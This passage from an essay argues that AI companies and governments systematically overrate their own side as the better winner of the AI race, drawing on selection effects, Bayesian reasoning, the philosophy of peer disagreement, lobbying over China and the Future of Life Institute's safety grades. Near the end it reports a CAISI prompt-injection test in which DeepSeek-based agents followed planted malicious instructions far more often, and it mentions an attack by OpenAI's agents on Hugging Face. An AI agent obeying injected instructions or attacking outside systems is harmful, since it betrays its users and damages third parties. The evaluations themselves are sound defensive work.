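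AI founders' errors are probably not independent either, because the founders read the same papers and many have worked together. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, the most optimistic of five people overestimates by 0.82 on average. If the errors are identical, all five are equally optimistic, and either all of them enter or none does. Correlation therefore weakens the effect of selection, but a whole field can then make the same mistake.

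Another remedy is for everyone who could take the step to vote on it and accept the result. Bostrom and colleagues object that this leaves out some people who cannot take the step only because they once judged it harmful and never developed the means, which skews the vote towards going ahead. A vote among the heads of AI companies would be skewed in the same way.

The usual objection is that lone dissenters have brought about much of what people now regard as progress. Bostrom and colleagues concede this, citing Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War when most colleagues with access to them presumably disagreed. An online essay, *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, makes the same point its main argument. Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that earlier societies may have deferred to authority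 so much that extra boldness did them good. Even if the objection succeeds, it counts only against deferring to the majority, and people who act alone would still tend to be those with the highest estimates.

### Who joins and who leaves

Employees also self-select, since a researcher with three job offers will usually take the one from the company they rate most highly. If the three companies are equally good and the researcher's errors have a standard deviation of 1, the chosen company's rating will be too high by 0.85 on average. Smith and Winkler (2007), correcting their own paper on this "optimizer's curse", confirmed that the overestimate shrinks as the true values of the options move apart. A researcher who picks a laboratory that really is far more careful than the rest will therefore be only slightly too optimistic about it.

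Departures can raise the average confidence within a company without changing anybody's mind. Suppose that 1,000 employees estimate the value gap in their company's favour, and that their estimates are normally distributed with an average of zero and a standard deviation of 1. If everyone below −1 resigns, about 160 people leave and the average among the rest rises to 0.29. Anthropic has lost critics in this way, including the safety researchers Mrinank Sharma and Jacob Coxon. People who leave may also found a rival. According to Transformer, researchers alarmed by OpenAI's pace left to start Anthropic, which removed some doubters from OpenAI and added another confident competitor to the race.

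Some of those who stay are worried about AI. Evan Hubinger works at Anthropic despite his fears about superintelligence, and Dario Amodei, its chief executive, has put the chance of a civilisation-scale catastrophe at 10 to 25%. Someone who is very afraid of AI has more reason to join whichever company seems safest, so that company can end up with staff who are unusually worried about the technology and confident in their employer.

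Pay and shares strengthen this confidence in two ways. Employees whose shares will be worth more if the company wins have a motive to believe that it deserves to, which is the usual setting for motivated reasoning. Shares also attract people who already believe in the company, because a doubter will value them less and may turn down an offer that a believer accepts. Either process would produce well-paid employees who trust their employer, so their trust doesn't show which is at work. Resigning can also be expensive for someone with a stake as large as Josh Achiam's in OpenAI, although Achiam, who objected to Elon Musk's haste, shows that people with shares can still speak up.

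Investors may have selected founders as well. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the institute now called MIRI, and Nate Soares, who runs it, discuss this in *Making Sense of the Death Race*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They suspect that in 2015 a talented executive could raise tens of millions of dollars by calling AI a threat to the world. They say they tried adding that building it was therefore unacceptable, and met with little sympathy. They compete with the laboratories for attention, so their account of who was ignored is hardly neutral. But donors who wanted to do something about AI may plausibly have preferred people who offered to build it.

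### Who promoted the race with China

Companies have also used the belief that their country should win to lobby the government. *When the Chips Are Down* (2026), by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, Yi-Ling Liu, Coleman Snell and Shakeel Hashim, traces how the American technology industry promoted the story of an AI race with China. The story began with a real event, Beijing's 2017 AI plan, and American technology and defence companies took it up almost at once. Liu summarises the findings in Transformer, which Hashim edits.

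| Who invoked China | When | What they wanted |
|---|---|---|
| Mark Zuckerberg, testifying after the Cambridge Analytica scandal | 2018 | Fewer limits on technology such as facial recognition |
| A national commission on AI, chaired by Google's former chief executive Eric Schmidt | 2021 | Five times as much Pentagon spending on AI, closer ties with AI companies, tighter export controls |
| Palantir and Scale AI | Early 2020s | A larger military budget for AI |
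| Andreessen Horowitz, an investment firm | 2024 | Defeat of SB 1047, a California bill requiring safety tests |
| The American Edge Project, funded by Meta | 2025 | No "patchwork" of state laws |
| OpenAI | 2025 | Relief from state laws, access to copyrighted data, help with infrastructure |

Some AI companies benefited from competition with China. The Pentagon's AI funding request rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024. Palantir won contracts worth up to $10 billion, and Scale AI won one worth $249 million. Samm Sacks of New America told Liu it was an open secret in Washington: "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done".

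OpenAI's submission on the Trump administration's AI Action Plan is the clearest example, because readers can compare the company's argument with its requests. OpenAI (2025) warned that the Chinese Communist Party was determined to overtake the United States by 2030. It asked the federal government to shield companies that voluntarily cooperated with it from state rules on the security of frontier models, and named SB 1047 as an example. It also wanted tax credits, loans and faster permits for data centres, quicker government purchases of AI, and a guarantee that American companies could keep training on copyrighted material. If only Chinese developers had that freedom, OpenAI wrote, "the race for AI is effectively over". Liu counts more than 30 mentions of China in the document, with at least one supporting every proposal.

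Competition with China is more relevant to some of these requests than to others. If Chinese developers can train on copyrighted books and American ones cannot, the Americans are at a real disadvantage. The case against state safety rules is weaker, because the submission shows that the rules would burden American companies but not that the burden would be enough to lose them the race. OpenAI would also have wanted most of these things if China had no AI industry. Fortune (2025) noted that Altman, who had often asked for regulation, now sought protection from it. Two months later, Altman told the Senate that he wanted sensible regulation "that does not slow us down". *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) records that senators of both parties spoke of beating China at that hearing.

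Selection also affects whom lawmakers hear from. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (Leach, 2026) analysed six Senate hearings on AI oversight held in 2023 and 2024, with 21 witnesses and 15 hours of testimony. The participants came overwhelmingly from the technology industry, and Leach found that they portrayed other ways of governing AI as anything from unworkable to anti-American. Senators who learn about AI mostly from people building it will hear from few witnesses who decided that nobody should build it.

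Companies have also used the race with China to argue for opposite policies. Anthropic cites China as a reason to restrict chip exports, while Nvidia, which sells the chips, says that America wins by sharing its technology with the world. At least one of them must be wrong about which policy helps the United States, and each favours the policy that suits its business. Zuckerberg warned about Chinese competitors two years after he jogged around Tiananmen Square to court the Chinese government. China had changed in the meantime, for example by publishing its 2017 AI plan, but his interests had changed too.

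### When an interested party is right

None of this shows that the companies are insincere or mistaken. Liu accepts that some advocates of the story are true believers with legitimate concerns. Vaccine makers profit when people believe in vaccination, and vaccines still work. An interest in a claim explains why people repeat it so often and so loudly, but judging whether China would be a dangerous winner requires evidence about China.

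Belief can also come before the financial interest. Leopold Aschenbrenner published his warning about a Chinese victory in June 2024 and soon afterwards launched an investment fund that now reportedly manages over $1.5 billion, mainly in energy, chips and data centres. Someone who sincerely expected a trillion-dollar building boom would invest this way, though it also looks like profiting from a scare. Whatever his motives, he would now lose a great deal by changing his mind.

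The study traces how the industry used the story, so it cannot show how many people with nothing to gain believed it too. Liu does criticise some of her own side, though. She discloses in the article that Transformer's main funder, the foundation formerly called Open Philanthropy, also funded two of the research centres she credits with shaping President Biden's chip controls.

### Optimism without greed

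Yudkowsky and Soares describe how a researcher at OpenAI might reason that if the company is going to destroy the world with or without their help, they may as well take the salary and the fame. Some people at AI companies do talk like this, but Yudkowsky and Soares think it is "somewhat overdoing things" to explain the whole industry by such incentives. They give more weight to ordinary optimism about a first attempt and to a culture that has grown used to extreme risk. Bridge engineers usually aim for less than a 1 in 100,000 chance of serious failure over fifty years, while AI researchers exchange guesses above 10% that their work will cause a catastrophe.

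Their best evidence is that inventors have often harmed themselves. Thomas Midgley, who insisted that leaded petrol was safe, gave himself lead poisoning, and the Austrian rocket pioneer Max Valier died when one of his engines exploded. Neither man could have gained from harming himself. Anaesthetists didn't profit either from the death rate they tolerated for decades, until simple monitoring standards in the 1980s cut it a hundredfold. People can evidently underestimate a danger even when they gain nothing by it.

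Yudkowsky and Soares also guess that AI researchers often cite China as the reason for their work because it sounds right, whatever first drew them into the field. The private emails partly support this, since they show that Altman and Musk wanted to beat Google in 2015. But Altman was warning American officials about China by 2017, and people can find a good reason for a project after starting it.

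Yudkowsky and Soares agree with the selection argument on the main point. Some people in 2015 expected that controlling superintelligence would be very hard, they write, and "None of them founded OpenAI." They disagree about the remedy with those who blame money. If founders and staff are mostly sincere optimists, cutting their pay or taking away their shares would do little to change what they believe. Selection also affects the critics. A researcher who thinks that superintelligence will probably be safe is unlikely to spend a career at MIRI, so its staff probably overestimate the danger for the same reason that a founder probably overestimates the value gap.

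## What follows from every side believing the same thing

Most founders, employees and officials in the AI race would think their own side would be the better winner even if it were not, because of who joins a side and how people judge it once they have joined. Some of them may still be right, but their confidence gives other people very little evidence of that, and they should give it less weight than they do.

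Suppose several companies agree that the best winner is the one least likely to cause a catastrophe that kills everyone, and each believes it is that company. At most one of them can be right. Evidence supports a claim only if it is more likely to appear when the claim is true than when it is false. Each company would very probably believe it was the best whether or not it was, so its belief is almost no evidence that it is.

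### How little the claim is worth

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, shows how little. Take five companies that an observer cannot tell apart, so that each has a 20% chance of being the best. Suppose the best company would claim to be the best with probability 0.99, and each of the others would do so with probability 0.95. When one company makes the claim, the chance that it is the best becomes

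(0.99 × 0.20) / (0.99 × 0.20 + 0.95 × 0.80) = 0.198 / 0.958 ≈ 21%.

Even this small gain disappears when the other four companies make the same claim. An observer would be equally likely to hear all five claims whichever company is best, so each company's probability of being the best returns to exactly 20%.

Other behaviour would be more informative. The table compares the claim with two alternatives, using invented probabilities and the same 20% starting chance that the company is the best. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the behaviour if the company is the best, divided by its probability if it is not.

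| What the company does | Probability if best | Probability if not best | Likelihood ratio | New chance that it is best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claims to be the best | 0.99 | 0.95 | 1.04 | 21% |
| Declines to claim it | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.2 | 5% |
| Passes a hard test that most rivals would fail | 0.5 | 0.1 | 5 | 56% |

The best company would almost always claim to be the best winner, but this is weak evidence because the other companies make the same claim. Passing a hard test is much stronger evidence, even if the best company would fail it half the time, because the others would rarely pass.

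The result depends heavily on the figure of 0.95. If companies that were not the best made the claim only half the time, hearing it would raise the chance from 20% to 33%. If they made it a fifth of the time, the chance would rise to 55%. One way to challenge the argument is to find competitors who have said that a rival would be the better winner. Musk conceded that a for-profit AI company, including his own, creates a safety risk, and Hubinger admitted that Anthropic has no plan yet for aligning superintelligence, but neither ranked a rival above his own company.

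### Disagreeing with an equal

The calculation applies to an outsider who knows only that a company makes the claim. The company's leaders also know their own safety research, their colleagues and the arguments that persuaded them. Philosophers disagree about how much people in that position should change their minds when others who seem just as capable reach the opposite conclusion.

Elga (2007), in *Reflection and Disagreement*, imagines two friends who have always seemed equally good at judging horse races. They watch a race, and one is confident that Horse A won while the other is just as confident that Horse B did. Elga thinks each should now consider the two answers equally likely, which he calls the equal weight view. Suppose instead that one friend could reasonably be 70% sure she was right whenever they disagreed. After a hundred disagreements, she would expect to have been right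 about seventy times, and would conclude that she was the better judge without checking any of the results. Elga finds this absurd, and infers that being 70% sure was unreasonable.

A laboratory can make this mistake over several years. Its staff disagree with a rival about whether to release a model's weights, how soon to launch a product and how much testing is enough. Each time they decide they were right, and they come to believe the rival has a long record of bad judgement. Unless events have settled some of those disputes, that belief is based only on the staff's own opinions.

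Under Elga's exact rule, people who discover a disagreement should give themselves the same chance of being right that they would have given before thinking the dispute through, allowing for the circumstances. If you know that hot weather muddles your friend but not you, and the day is hot, you may favour your own answer. In the AI race, the important circumstance is that each party is ranking itself. Anyone told in advance that five companies would all rank themselves first would expect at least four of them to be wrong. Elga's rule then gives each company a 20% chance of being right, the same answer as Bayes' rule.

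Christensen, in *Disagreement as Evidence*, defends a similar principle called Independence. When you judge how far to trust someone who disagrees with you, you should set aside the reasoning behind your own view. In his example, two friends who have been right equally often when splitting restaurant bills in their heads disagree one evening about whether each owes $43 or $45. It would be silly for the one who got $43 to say that her friend must have slipped this time, since the answer is $43. Laboratory staff who say that a rival would agree with them if it took safety seriously are reasoning in the same way.

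Christensen also describes a case that seems to favour standing firm. This time the first friend works out the sum on paper in two ways and checks it repeatedly on a calculator, getting $43 each time, but the other says her calculator keeps giving $45. Many people think the first friend can stay confident. Christensen suggests this need not conflict with his principle. Two people who really checked so carefully would almost never get different answers, so one of them is probably confused, joking or lying, and the first friend can rule this out more easily for herself than for the other.

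Careful, honest people often disagree widely about the risk of catastrophe, far more than they do about sums done on a calculator. A rival's different estimate therefore gives an AI company little reason to suspect a lie, even if the company can argue that it knows its own sincerity and can only guess at its rival's.

### Why the original evidence still counts

Kelly, in *Peer Disagreement and Higher Order Evidence*, rejects the equal weight view. In his example, two people study the same evidence and arrive at 80% and 20% confidence in a hypothesis. Under the equal weight view, both should move to 50%, whatever the evidence supports. Kelly argues that if it supports 20%, the person who read it correctly has less reason to move than the person who misread it. He also objects that the view makes it too easy to become reasonable. Two people with confidences of 70% and 90%, when the evidence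 supports only 30%, could compare notes, settle on 80% and count themselves justified. Colleagues who discuss their laboratory's merits only with one another run the same risk of counting a shared misreading as justified.

Kelly thinks that even people who are right should take others' disagreement into account. He describes a mathematician who proves a famous conjecture and shows the proof to one colleague after another, each of whom independently judges it unsound. The proof is correct, but the mathematician should still become less certain, because people who reason badly can feel as sure as people who reason well. Similarly, someone who chooses between two job offers while drunk should trust the decision less, even if they weighed every consideration perfectly. On Kelly's Total Evidence View, a reasonable belief depends both on the original evidence and on what others have concluded from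 it. Their opinions count for more when that evidence is thin and when many people have judged it independently.

Christensen replies that his view concerns only how to respond to the fact of disagreement. People who misread the evidence and then compromise with someone else have responded properly to the disagreement, but they have not made up for their original mistake.

For AI companies, the practical difference between the two views is small. Kelly's view would let a company keep most of its confidence if it had something like a mathematical proof that it was the safest. No company has anything close to that, because nobody has tested a safety plan on a superintelligence. A company that is right about itself may be more reasonable than its rivals, but its leaders cannot tell from their own position that they are right.

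Taking others' opinions seriously can also raise confidence. Christensen describes a doctor who is 97% sure of the right dose of a drug and learns that an equally qualified colleague is 96% sure of the same dose. The doctor should become more confident, even though the average of the two figures is below 97%. Hubinger at Anthropic and Pachocki at OpenAI work for rival companies, and both have written that nobody yet knows how to align far more capable systems. Neither had an obvious commercial reason to say so. Their agreement is stronger evidence than either company's view of itself, though weaker than if they had never read the same research. Christensen illustrates the importance of independence with 117 people who reject a claim. The few who accept it should worry if the 117 thought about it separately, but much less if 116 of them took the word of the 117th.

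### Beliefs with the wrong kind of cause

Rivals' disagreement is one reason to doubt that one's own side would be the better winner, and the way people came to believe it is another. The philosopher G. A. Cohen chose Oxford over Harvard for graduate school in 1961. He later noticed that people who had studied at Oxford tended to accept a distinction between statements true by definition and statements true because of facts about the world, while people from Harvard tended to reject it, although both groups knew the same arguments. He found it disturbing that he probably believed in the distinction because he had gone to Oxford. A researcher is in a similar position if they chose between offers from Anthropic and OpenAI and now think their employer is the more responsible company.

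Vavova (2016) uses Cohen's story in *Irrelevant Influences* to ask when such a cause should weaken a belief. It cannot always do so, because upbringing and accident affect nearly everything people believe. Some people reply that if they have good reasons for a belief, they were lucky to be raised in a way that led them to it. Vavova thinks this reply is too easy. She imagines volunteers who read some data and become convinced that pets help chronically ill elderly patients. The experimenters then tell them that half of the group saw hidden images designed to make them misread the data, without saying which half. A volunteer cannot dismiss this by saying that the data really were convincing, because they would have seemed convincing either way.

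Everybody knows that their judgement might be distorted, but the volunteers have learned that theirs probably is, or at least that the odds are even. Vavova thinks this is what calls for a change of mind. Her principle is that people should revise a belief to the extent that they have good reason, independent of the belief and the arguments for it, to think they are mistaken. How much they should revise it, and in which direction, depends on how likely and how strong the distortion is and which way it skews their judgement.

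People in the AI race have reasons of this kind to doubt their view of their own side. Taking a side changed the predictions of Spamann's students, and companies attract and keep people who think well of them. Both facts suggest that a competitor's view of itself is too favourable, and neither depends on an argument about which company is best. They are weaker evidence than the volunteers have in Vavova's story, where they know the exact odds.

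White (2010), in *You just believe that because*, separates the causes of a belief from the grounds for it. Remembering that a friend's baby is named Owen both causes and justifies the belief that the baby is probably a boy. According to Vavova, White thinks that causes with no bearing on the truth are troubling only because they draw attention to people who disagree. Vavova answers that a whole population could share a bias and have nobody to disagree with.

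Her answer matters for one of the race's central assumptions, that somebody will build the technology anyway. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google disagree about which of them should win, but hardly anyone running an AI company disputes this assumption. If White were right, there would be little reason to doubt it, because so few insiders dissent. But people who thought the technology could be stopped had less reason to found a laboratory, so the founders would agree whether or not the assumption was true.

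Yarandi argues in *On the Practical Significance of Irrelevant Factors* that learning of a cause that may have distorted a belief can give people a reason to act on that possibility, even when it does not justify giving up the belief. A company would do this by seeking evidence its staff did not produce.

### Why honest rivals should not agree to disagree

A theorem in the economist Robert Aumann's *Agreeing to Disagree* (1976) makes lasting disagreement look even stranger. If two people start with the same probabilities, and their current probabilities for some event are common knowledge, then those current probabilities must be equal, even if the two have seen different evidence. Something is common knowledge between two people if both know it, each knows that the other knows it, each knows that the other knows that, and so on without end.

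A simplified example shows why. Laboratories A and B both start at even odds that A would be the safer winner. A runs private tests and gets a result that is four times as likely if A is safer, so it raises its estimate to 80%. B runs separate tests and gets a result that is twice as likely if B is safer, so it lowers its estimate for A to 33%. They then exchange estimates but keep the tests secret. If they trust each other, they can work out from the estimates how strong each result was. Combining both results gives odds of two to one that A is safer, so both settle on 67%. That is higher than the midpoint of their earlier estimates because A had the stronger evidence. In an extract posted on Econlib, the economists Tyler Cowen and Robin Hanson describe another person's opinion as a powerful summary of everything that person knows.

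Competitors in the AI race do not meet the conditions of Aumann's theorem. They may start from different probabilities, as the founders in Van den Steen's model do. The theorem also assumes that people reason perfectly, and the experiments on lawsuits show that taking a side is enough to bias people's reasoning. Above all, competitors do not know one another's real estimates. Altman can read what Amodei publishes, but he cannot be sure that Amodei believes it or based it on evidence. If B believes that A would announce 80% whatever A's tests showed, B learns nothing from the figure.

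The example also suggests that the companies could keep their research secret and still move closer to agreement if each trusted the other to report its conclusions honestly, but distrust prevents this. Aumann's theorem does not identify who is at fault when people keep disagreeing. One reasonable laboratory would still disagree with its four rivals if all four were unreasonable.

### Equal claims and unequal merit

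This argument does not imply that any of the five companies is wrong about itself, so it does not treat a belief as false because of its origin. People can hold a true belief for bad reasons, and the best company would be overconfident too. The argument leaves each company at the 20% it started with. A driver who notices that the fuel gauge is stuck at "full" should find another way to measure the fuel, not assume that the tank is empty. Similarly, a leader who suspects a bias should not conclude that a rival must be better.

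A more serious danger is false equivalence, treating both sides as equally good because both say they are good. In the American Civil War, the Union and the Confederacy each claimed to defend liberty, and Abraham Lincoln noted in his second inaugural address in 1865 that both read the same Bible and prayed to the same God for help. Yet the Confederacy was fighting to preserve a society that held about 3.5 million people in slavery. In 1861 its vice-president, Alexander Stephens, called racial inequality the cornerstone of the new government. The Union also had slave states and many citizens who despised Black people, but by any standard that counts the enslaved, a Confederate victory would have been far worse.

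Both armies had plenty of sincere soldiers in 1861, so an observer could have learned almost nothing from their sincerity about which side deserved to win. The slave markets, what Stephens said and the people who risked their lives to escape north were much better evidence, and none of it depended on how the Union felt about itself.

In the race with China, too, American and Chinese officials each describe their own side as responsible and the other as a threat, and these descriptions roughly cancel out. But China's surveillance and detention of Uyghurs would still be evidence about a Chinese victory even if nobody in Washington thought well of the United States. The OpenAI agents' attack on Hugging Face would likewise be evidence about American companies even if no Chinese writer had mentioned it. People who conclude that the rivals are equally good or equally dangerous have treated the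 starting point of an inquiry as its result, a mistake that most benefits whichever competitor is worst.

The starting odds don't have to be equal either. Suppose evidence that anyone can check gives one company a 40% chance of being the safest of the five. Its own claim to be the safest would raise the figure only to 41%, but it would still be the company most likely to be the safest. Competitors may also ask whether a rival is their equal as a judge. Elga gives the example of Ann and Beth, who disagree about abortion and about the linked questions of souls, rights and the treatment of dying infants. Ann thinks Beth is wrong on most of the linked questions, so she has no reason to regard Beth as an equal on abortion. If Ann also set aside the linked questions, she would have too little left to judge Beth by.

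Elga uses this to explain why his view does not force people to give up every controversial opinion. By this reasoning, an American official would not have to give a Communist Party theorist's judgement equal weight on how governments should treat dissidents. The American laboratories have less reason to discount each other's judgement. Amodei and Altman worked together for years, and people across the industry read the same research and fear many of the same dangers. Elga says that people who share most of their outlook and disagree about a few things should give each other's opinions significant weight. Christensen adds that Ann might still respect Beth's honesty, intelligence and knowledge of the arguments, which may be enough to make Beth's opinion count.

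The symmetry argument applies only to predictions about a standard the rivals share, because differences in values are not errors. Many claims mix values with predictions. An official who fears a Chinese victory may think that Chinese developers are more likely to lose control of their AI, and may also hate the idea of living under Chinese influence if those developers keep control. Chinese officials make the opposite prediction about losing control, so the official has to be less confident in that prediction, but doesn't have to dislike Chinese influence any less.

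A company could also point out that philosophers have not settled how to respond to disagreement. When Christensen wrote, he thought opinion on his own view was about evenly split, and he accepted that he should therefore not be confident of it. But he notes that the same difficulty arises in theory for a much weaker principle that few people would reject, which is that someone who has thought about a question for ten minutes should become less sure of their answer on learning that many better-informed people have independently reached the opposite one. Elga, Kelly, Christensen and Vavova disagree about how much people should adjust their confidence, but all of them reject the idea that people may ignore evidence that they have made a mistake.

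### How far to shrink an estimate

A competitor that accepts the argument needs a better figure for the value gap than its first one. With two rivals, A's advantage over B is the exact opposite of B's advantage over A. Someone who knows nothing else about them should therefore expect a gap of zero, and A should pull its own estimate towards zero. How far depends on how much competitors really differ and how large the errors in such estimates usually are. If both follow a bell curve, the best estimate is

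(own estimate − usual bias) × *D*² / (*D*² + *E*²),

where *D* is the typical size of real differences between competitors, *E* is the typical size of random errors, and the usual bias is the amount by which people in that position tend to favour themselves.

The company in the first section's example believed the gap in catastrophe risk was 15 percentage points, and racing made sense only if the true gap was more than 10. The table shows how much of the 15-point gap remains, with and without an assumed bias of 5 points.

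| Typical random error | Best estimate, no bias | Best estimate, bias of 5 points |
|---|---|---|
| Half the size of real differences | 12 | 8 |
| Equal to real differences | 7.5 | 5 |
| Twice the size of real differences | 3 | 2 |

Racing remains justified in only one of the six cases, where estimates are fairly accurate and people do not favour their own side. Nobody has measured these errors for AI companies, but they are probably large, since well-informed people put the overall risk of catastrophe anywhere from a few per cent to near certainty. However, comparing two risks can be easier than measuring either. A mechanic may know that one car has worse brakes than another without knowing how often either will crash. Halving the estimate is therefore a reasonable minimum for predictions about superintelligence, and a company whose case rests mostly on its own good character should cut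 it further.

A company can estimate its advantage more accurately if it knows what its rival believes. Suppose company A is truly 5 points ahead of company B, and each overestimates its own position by 10. A will think it is ahead by 15 points, and B will think it is ahead by 5. Subtracting B's figure from A's and halving the result gives the true gap of 5, because the two biases cancel out. The method fails if one company is much more biased than the other, or if either exaggerates because it knows how the other will use the figure. It still gives a company a reason to ask what its rival honestly thinks before dismissing the rival's view.

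A company with checkable evidence in its favour can start from an estimate above zero. Suppose outsiders looking at that evidence would put its advantage at 6 points, and its own estimate is 15. If there is no bias and random errors are as large as real differences, the best estimate is halfway between the two, at 10.5, which is just enough to justify racing in the example.

The break-even figure already includes the chance that a rival wins, so it covers the loss to an arrogant company that leaders may worry about if they hold back. The worry is better founded over many years, because if only modest companies hold back, arrogant ones will gradually fill the industry. The outside evidence a company would need to keep its estimate high would also let everyone else tell modest companies from arrogant ones.

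## What expert ratings and inspections can show

Experts already grade AI companies on safety, the US government tests Chinese models against American ones, and political scientists score how democratic each country is. In 2026, outside assessors began working inside Anthropic and OpenAI. Any of these assessments could help show who would be the better race winner, but only if the people making them meet demanding conditions.

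### What a credible test needs

The judges should choose their criteria before they know the results. Otherwise they can pick the measures on which their favourite does best, much as the Pennsylvania teachers' unions and school boards chose which districts to compare salaries with. The judges should have nothing to gain from any particular winner, and a competitor should be able to raise its score only by becoming safer.

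Rival laboratories need to accept a test before they take it. If a laboratory agrees that a bad score would count against it, it cannot easily blame a biased judge later. One that refuses to agree may have a good objection to the test, but then a good score should not count in its favor either.

Finally, the test has to predict what a competitor would do after winning, which is the hardest condition to meet. A bank can check whether its credit scores predict defaults by looking at which borrowers repaid their loans. Nobody has won the AI race yet, so there is no record of how a winner behaves to check the test against.

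Winning would also remove many of the reasons competitors have to behave well. Today an AI company's customers can switch to a rival, its researchers can resign and join one, and governments can fine it. A company with a lasting monopoly on the most capable AI might have little to fear from any of them. Its good conduct now may come from good character or from these pressures, which might end if it won. Sutskever and Brockman had a similar worry in 2017, when they doubted that Musk would still want to share control once AGI was near. Rules about who can dismiss a leader or overrule a company may therefore be a better guide to its conduct after winning than the leader's present behaviour, provided the rules would still hold then.

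### Grades for nine companies

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, ranks nine companies directly in the fourth edition of its *AI Safety Index* (July 2026). The index uses 37 indicators, ranging from benchmark scores to whistleblower protections, in six domains: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks (a company's rules for handling dangerous models), existential safety, governance, and information sharing.

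The institute's staff collected public documents and sent each company a 35-question survey. Seven experts then graded the companies in the domains they knew best. The institute says it chose the experts for their expertise and lack of conflicts of interest. They include Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard AI textbook, and Yi Zeng, founding dean of the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance. Each company's overall score is the average of its six domain scores, with an A worth 4, a C worth 2 and an F worth 0.

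| Company | Winter 2025 grade | Summer 2026 grade | Summer 2026 score | Existential safety | Answered survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | 2.66 | D+ | Yes |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | 2.28 | D+ | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | 2.01 | D | Yes |
| Meta | D | D+ | 1.32 | F | Yes |
| Z.ai (Zhipu) | D | D- | 0.88 | F | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- | 0.87 | F | No |
| xAI | D | F | 0.65 | F | No |
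| DeepSeek | D | F | 0.47 | F | No |
| Mistral (France) | Not graded | F | 0.33 | F | No |

Only Meta's grade rose between the two editions, while four companies' grades fell. Some of the change may be because the institute added a panel member and two indicators, on safety incidents and military work. But the reviewers also cited reports that people had used xAI's Grok to make sexual images of minors, and they criticised the leading companies for weakening earlier promises to pause.

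The institute fixes its indicators in advance and changes few of them between editions, but it lets each expert decide how much weight to give each indicator. It also keeps individual grades confidential, so readers cannot check whether Zeng graded the Chinese companies more generously than his colleagues did, or whether one harsh reviewer lowered a company's grade.

The institute has no obvious reason to favour one company over another, but in October 2025 it organised a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that developers can do so safely. One of the 37 indicators is whether a company answered the institute's survey, and another is whether it endorsed that statement. A company that thinks it should build superintelligence carefully therefore cannot earn full marks without rejecting its own plan.

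Some panel members hold strong views too. David Krueger, who initiated the 2023 statement on extinction risk, told the Future of Life Institute that the companies' lack of progress towards credible safety plans is "scandalous". Like MIRI's staff, experts on AI's dangers are a self-selected group, so the panel is probably harsher than a random group of AI researchers would be. That would lower every company's grade but should have little effect on the ranking.

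The choice of indicators could distort the ranking more. One indicator is whether a company stops users from retraining its models to remove the safeguards. A developer that publishes its weights can hardly do this. None of the 37 indicators raises a company's score for giving many people access to AI. Someone who mainly fears that a few companies will control AI would choose different indicators, and Meta might do better on them.

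The five companies that answered the survey also have the five highest scores. Answering earns credit on one indicator and can supply evidence for others, but careful companies may also be more willing to answer. The institute says it cannot verify what companies report and has to assume official statements are truthful. A company could therefore improve its grade partly by writing better documents.

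Comparisons between countries are even less reliable. DeepSeek, Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and Mistral have published no safety framework, but Chinese companies often follow state rules and draft standards where American companies write their own commitments. The institute therefore briefed its panel on Chinese regulation. It concedes that nobody can be sure whether companies are more likely to keep voluntary promises or to obey laws that are not yet in force.

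Existential safety is the domain closest to the shared standard of avoiding a catastrophe that kills everyone, and the leaders' grades in it hardly differ. Anthropic and OpenAI both received a D+. The reviewers found that even the top three had "no explicit safety strategy", but placed them above the others for their research and their support for outside researchers. Anthropic and OpenAI also received the same letter grade in risk assessment. When the letter grades are converted to numbers, nearly 60% of Anthropic's overall lead over OpenAI comes from governance and information sharing.

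Ratings can show that one company does better on safety than another without showing that either is safe enough. A company deciding whether to race needs to know how much its victory would reduce the risk of catastrophe, and nobody can convert Anthropic's lead of 0.38 grade points over OpenAI into that figure. One reviewer warned of "safety-washing", in which companies present their products as safer than the alternatives although the differences are marginal for the largest risks.

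The ranking is more useful to a researcher choosing an employer or a business choosing a supplier, since they will probably deal with one of these companies anyway. It could also encourage the race to the top that Amodei hopes for, if companies copy the practices that earn a rival better grades. But grades go out of date quickly. The institute stopped collecting evidence on 3 June, so the panel could not consider the July attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face.

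### Testing Chinese and American models

Tests of the models themselves depend less on what companies choose to publish. In September 2025, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), whose jailbreak figures Anthropic cites against China, compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones. When CAISI planted malicious instructions in the material AI agents were working on, agents running on DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times as likely as the American ones to follow the instructions. By CAISI's count, DeepSeek's models also repeated four times as many misleading Chinese government narratives as the American models did.

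CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, which has an interest in promoting American business. The White House told CAISI in its AI Action Plan to examine Chinese models, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick presented the results as evidence that relying on foreign AI is dangerous. That interest probably affected what the agency looked for. Its test of political narratives used only Beijing's, so it could not show whether American models repeat Washington's.

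A judge's stake in the result matters less when other people can repeat the test. DeepSeek publishes its weights, so a laboratory in Beijing or Geneva could run similar attacks and report a different result. METR, an American nonprofit that evaluates frontier AI models, has also tested DeepSeek and Alibaba Qwen models without the companies' involvement, according to its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*. Chinese officials could reasonably reject CAISI as a judge, but they would still have to address its jailbreak figures if independent researchers confirmed them.

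*Made-in China, Thinking in America* (Haslett, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models carry the values of the country that made them by giving two questionnaires to ten Chinese and ten American models. One has 36 statements about moral concerns such as care, loyalty and authority. The other has 19 questions from the World Values Survey about whether actions such as divorce, euthanasia and terrorism can be justified. Each model answered each questionnaire 20 times in every condition, in English and in Chinese, and the researchers compared the answers with those of thousands of Chinese and American people.

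On both questionnaires, all 20 models answered more like the American respondents than the Chinese ones. On the World Values Survey questions, Chinese models leaned towards American answers slightly less than American models did, but the difference was about a tenth the size of the overall lean. Prompting the models in Chinese or telling them that they were Chinese changed little. Like the American respondents, the models judged homosexuality and casual sex more justifiable than the Chinese respondents did, and corporal punishment less justifiable.

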